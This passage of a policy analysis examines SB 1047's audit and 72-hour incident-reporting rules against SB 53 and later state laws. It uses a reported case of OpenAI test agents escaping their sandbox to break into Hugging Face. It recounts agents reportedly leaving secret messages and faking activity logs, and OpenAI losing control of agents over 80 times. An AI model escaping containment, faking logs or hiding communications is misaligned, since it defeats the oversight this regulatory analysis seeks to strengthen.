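Researchers have meanwhile started to work out what a serious audit would involve. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues defined it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argued that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. They proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries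 to deceive the auditor.

A scale like this would have been useful to SB 1047's auditors, because the bill did not specify how thorough their audits had to be. One firm could have certified a developer after reading its documents for a week and another after spending months inside the company, and a reader of the redacted reports might not have been able to tell the difference.

For example, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling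 out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

METR's review shows why access matters. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and SB 1047 would have entitled auditors to see unredacted material of this kind. But access did not give METR a reliable way to measure the danger. METR was not conducting a legal audit and did not have to decide whether Anthropic had complied with a statute. An auditor with the same evidence could have reported gaps in Anthropic's case, but would still have had to guess whether the company had taken reasonable care.

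## Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours

Audits and compliance statements would have come once a year, too infrequently to help in an emergency, so SB 1047 also required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. This applied to incidents affecting a covered model or any version of it that the developer still controlled.

### What counted as an incident

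The California Legislature defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four routes:

- autonomous behavior by the model that no user had requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls, such as limits on modifying the model;
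- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers would have had to report a safety incident even if it had not yet caused harm. For example, if a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would have had to report the theft even if the thief had not yet run the model. The rule would also have applied to models that the public had never used. The bill exempted reasonable evaluation from several other duties but not from this one, so a dangerous failure during a safety test could have counted as a reportable incident.

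"Demonstrably" was hard to interpret because the bill did not set a minimum increase in risk or say what evidence would be enough. It was also unclear whether an event that only revealed a danger would have counted. Stolen weights plainly raise the risk, because a criminal may now have the model. But if a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it within a minute, the risk may be no higher than before, even though the engineers now know that the model is more dangerous than they thought. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that such an event had not increased the risk.

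That argument would have been a little strained, because lawmakers included autonomous behavior and failed controls on the list, and these often matter mainly as warnings. They also told courts to construe the act liberally. In June 2024 they had dropped a condition that autonomous behavior must "materially" increase the risk of a hazardous capability being used, as the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows.

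### When the 72 hours began

The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. If a security engineer found evidence at 6 p.m. on a Friday that an unknown account had copied the weights, the report would have been due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The company could not have waited until it knew who the thief was. But it might have argued that the 72 hours began only when the engineer told a manager, because the bill did not specify whose knowledge counted as the developer's.

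The 72-hour deadline depended on what the developer actually knew, so a developer that failed to notice an incident would not have been late, even if it should have noticed. The bill also did not expressly require developers to monitor their models for incidents. A careless developer could therefore have had fewer incidents to report than a careful one, although its carelessness might have breached other duties. Even a developer that knowingly missed the deadline would have risked a fine only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent danger.

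### What the Attorney General would have received

The bill did not specify a form or minimum contents for the report, so a two-sentence report might have complied. The developer did not have to update the report as it learned more, and nobody had to publish a summary.

Like the compliance statements, incident reports had no express exemption from the public records law, so a journalist might have been able to obtain them. This looks like an oversight, since a report on stolen weights could contain details as sensitive as anything in a protocol. The prospect of disclosure would also have given companies a reason to write as little as possible.

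Under the June 2024 draft, developers would have had the same deadline to report incidents to the Frontier Model Division, in a manner the division prescribed, and the division would have published the reports in anonymized form. Other developers could then have learned from a competitor's near miss. Readers might still have been able to work out which company had filed a report, because so few companies could afford to train a covered model. The division would also have issued guidance on which kinds of AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency.

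When lawmakers cut the division from the bill in August, they did not give the job of publishing reports to anyone else. The Government Operations Agency would have written yearly safety guidance without any express right to see the incident reports. Developers would have sent their reports directly to the Attorney General, who could sue them, and this would have given them another reason to be brief. The June draft only partly avoided that problem, because the division would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

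### Fifteen days or 72 hours

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents, citing its experience deploying models. It argued that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people responding to a potential incident than to help. This worry is reasonable because, in the first days after a suspected theft, the engineers who could explain what happened are also the ones who have to stop it, and a company's lawyers would want to check every line of a report to the Attorney General.

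Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline. In August, Anthropic still called it too short, but expected the burden of this and several other remaining provisions to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

The case for early notice is that people outside the company may need to act. A thief with a dangerous model can do a lot of harm in 15 days, and the state cannot warn likely targets about a theft it doesn't know about. If a model has attacked another company, the victim may still be trying to find out who is responsible.

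A law can meet both concerns by requiring two reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over. It also suggests reserving the most urgent deadlines for a small number of severe incidents.

SB 1047 in effect required only a brief initial notice within 72 hours. A developer could have met that deadline with a few lines, which considerably weakens Anthropic's objection. But because the bill did not require a thorough report afterward, the state might have learned quickly that something had gone wrong and then had to investigate to find out what.

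### The later state laws

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, the deadline Anthropic had wanted. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The larger change was in what developers have to report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

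- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

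The committee lists the requirements that actual harm occur among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition. Under these requirements, a developer whose weights are stolen does not have to tell the state until someone is injured or killed. The 24-hour rule does not appear to fill this gap, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, it would not cover a theft that threatened many lives but had not yet injured anyone.

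SB 53 is better on the paperwork.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Actual harm needed | No | Yes, for three of the four kinds |
| Contents | Not specified | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use |
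| New information | No rule | The developer may amend its report |
| Public records law | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Summary of reports | None | Yearly anonymized report to the Legislature and Governor from 2027 |

California's SB 53, as enacted, also lets state officials pass reports to the federal government. SB 1047 had no similar clause.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law of July 2026 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, as Arnold and Llerena point out. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. New York has combined a deadline like SB 1047's with SB 53's narrow definition. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois lawmakers generally chose the more robust version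 where the California and New York laws differed, so they may have followed New York on the deadline too. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 1047

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

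If SB 1047 had been in force and the models had passed its computing and cost thresholds, the incident would have best fit the bill's category for failure of controls, because the barrier between the agents and the internet failed. Autonomous behavior also fits fairly well. OpenAI had asked the models to hack but not to attack another company, though its lawyers might have argued that the agents were still pursuing their assigned task. The other two categories fit poorly, because the public accounts describe agents leaving a test environment, not stolen or escaped weights, and the damage was far short of a critical harm.

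OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the break-in had demonstrably increased the risk of such a harm. For more than two days, hundreds of agents with advanced hacking skills attacked another company's systems without permission. The risk of a much more serious crime was presumably higher then than while they were confined. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were looking for test answers and did limited damage, but a cautious company would have reported the break-in, and a court would probably have agreed that it had to.

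Senator Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. He was also talking about the bill as a whole rather than the reporting rule.

It would have been harder to settle when the 72 hours began. According to the complaint that the California Attorney General filed in November, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, the 72 hours would have started with Hugging Face's message. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. The report would have been due weeks earlier if OpenAI's staff had seen enough to form a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred,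 but signs that nobody noticed would not have started the 72 hours.

### The same break-in under SB 53

Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was not catastrophic, so SB 53 could have required a report only under its deception category. That category excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. Arnold and Llerena say a hacking test in a closed environment was arguably not designed to produce a real attack on an outside company, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

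They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet because the break-in was so far from causing mass injury or damage. But SB 53's wording suits a warning sign better than SB 1047's does, because an event can demonstrate a risk without increasing it.

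California's emergency office decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, told lawmakers on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings on the faked logs, so the decision is more debatable now. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and none of those incidents triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

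Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly that the law should not make companies establish whether an incident involved deception or greater risk before reporting it, because officials often need the report to find that out. They would instead require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and safety failures. They were criticizing laws now in force, but their argument also applies to SB 1047's use of "demonstrably".

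### When the authorities heard, and what California sued over

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the spokesperson gave no dates. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico story. Neither statement shows whether OpenAI notified the state within 72 hours.

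Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. In the complaint's introduction, it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details from investigators, not of missing a reporting deadline. The unfair competition law cited in the suit prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state could in principle base a claim on a breach of SB 53. That would be awkward because the state's own emergency office had said the break-in fell below the threshold.

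OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, Xinhua reported. SB 1047 would not necessarily have produced 80 reports, since OpenAI would first have judged which incidents demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But the Attorney General would have had a legal right to prompt reports of the ones that did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

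In August OpenAI asked California to go beyond incident reporting and have SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot easily afford the monitoring, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. Monitoring would address a weakness in both SB 53 and SB 1047, since a company can report only the incidents it notices. OpenAI, for example, said it learned of this attack from the victim.
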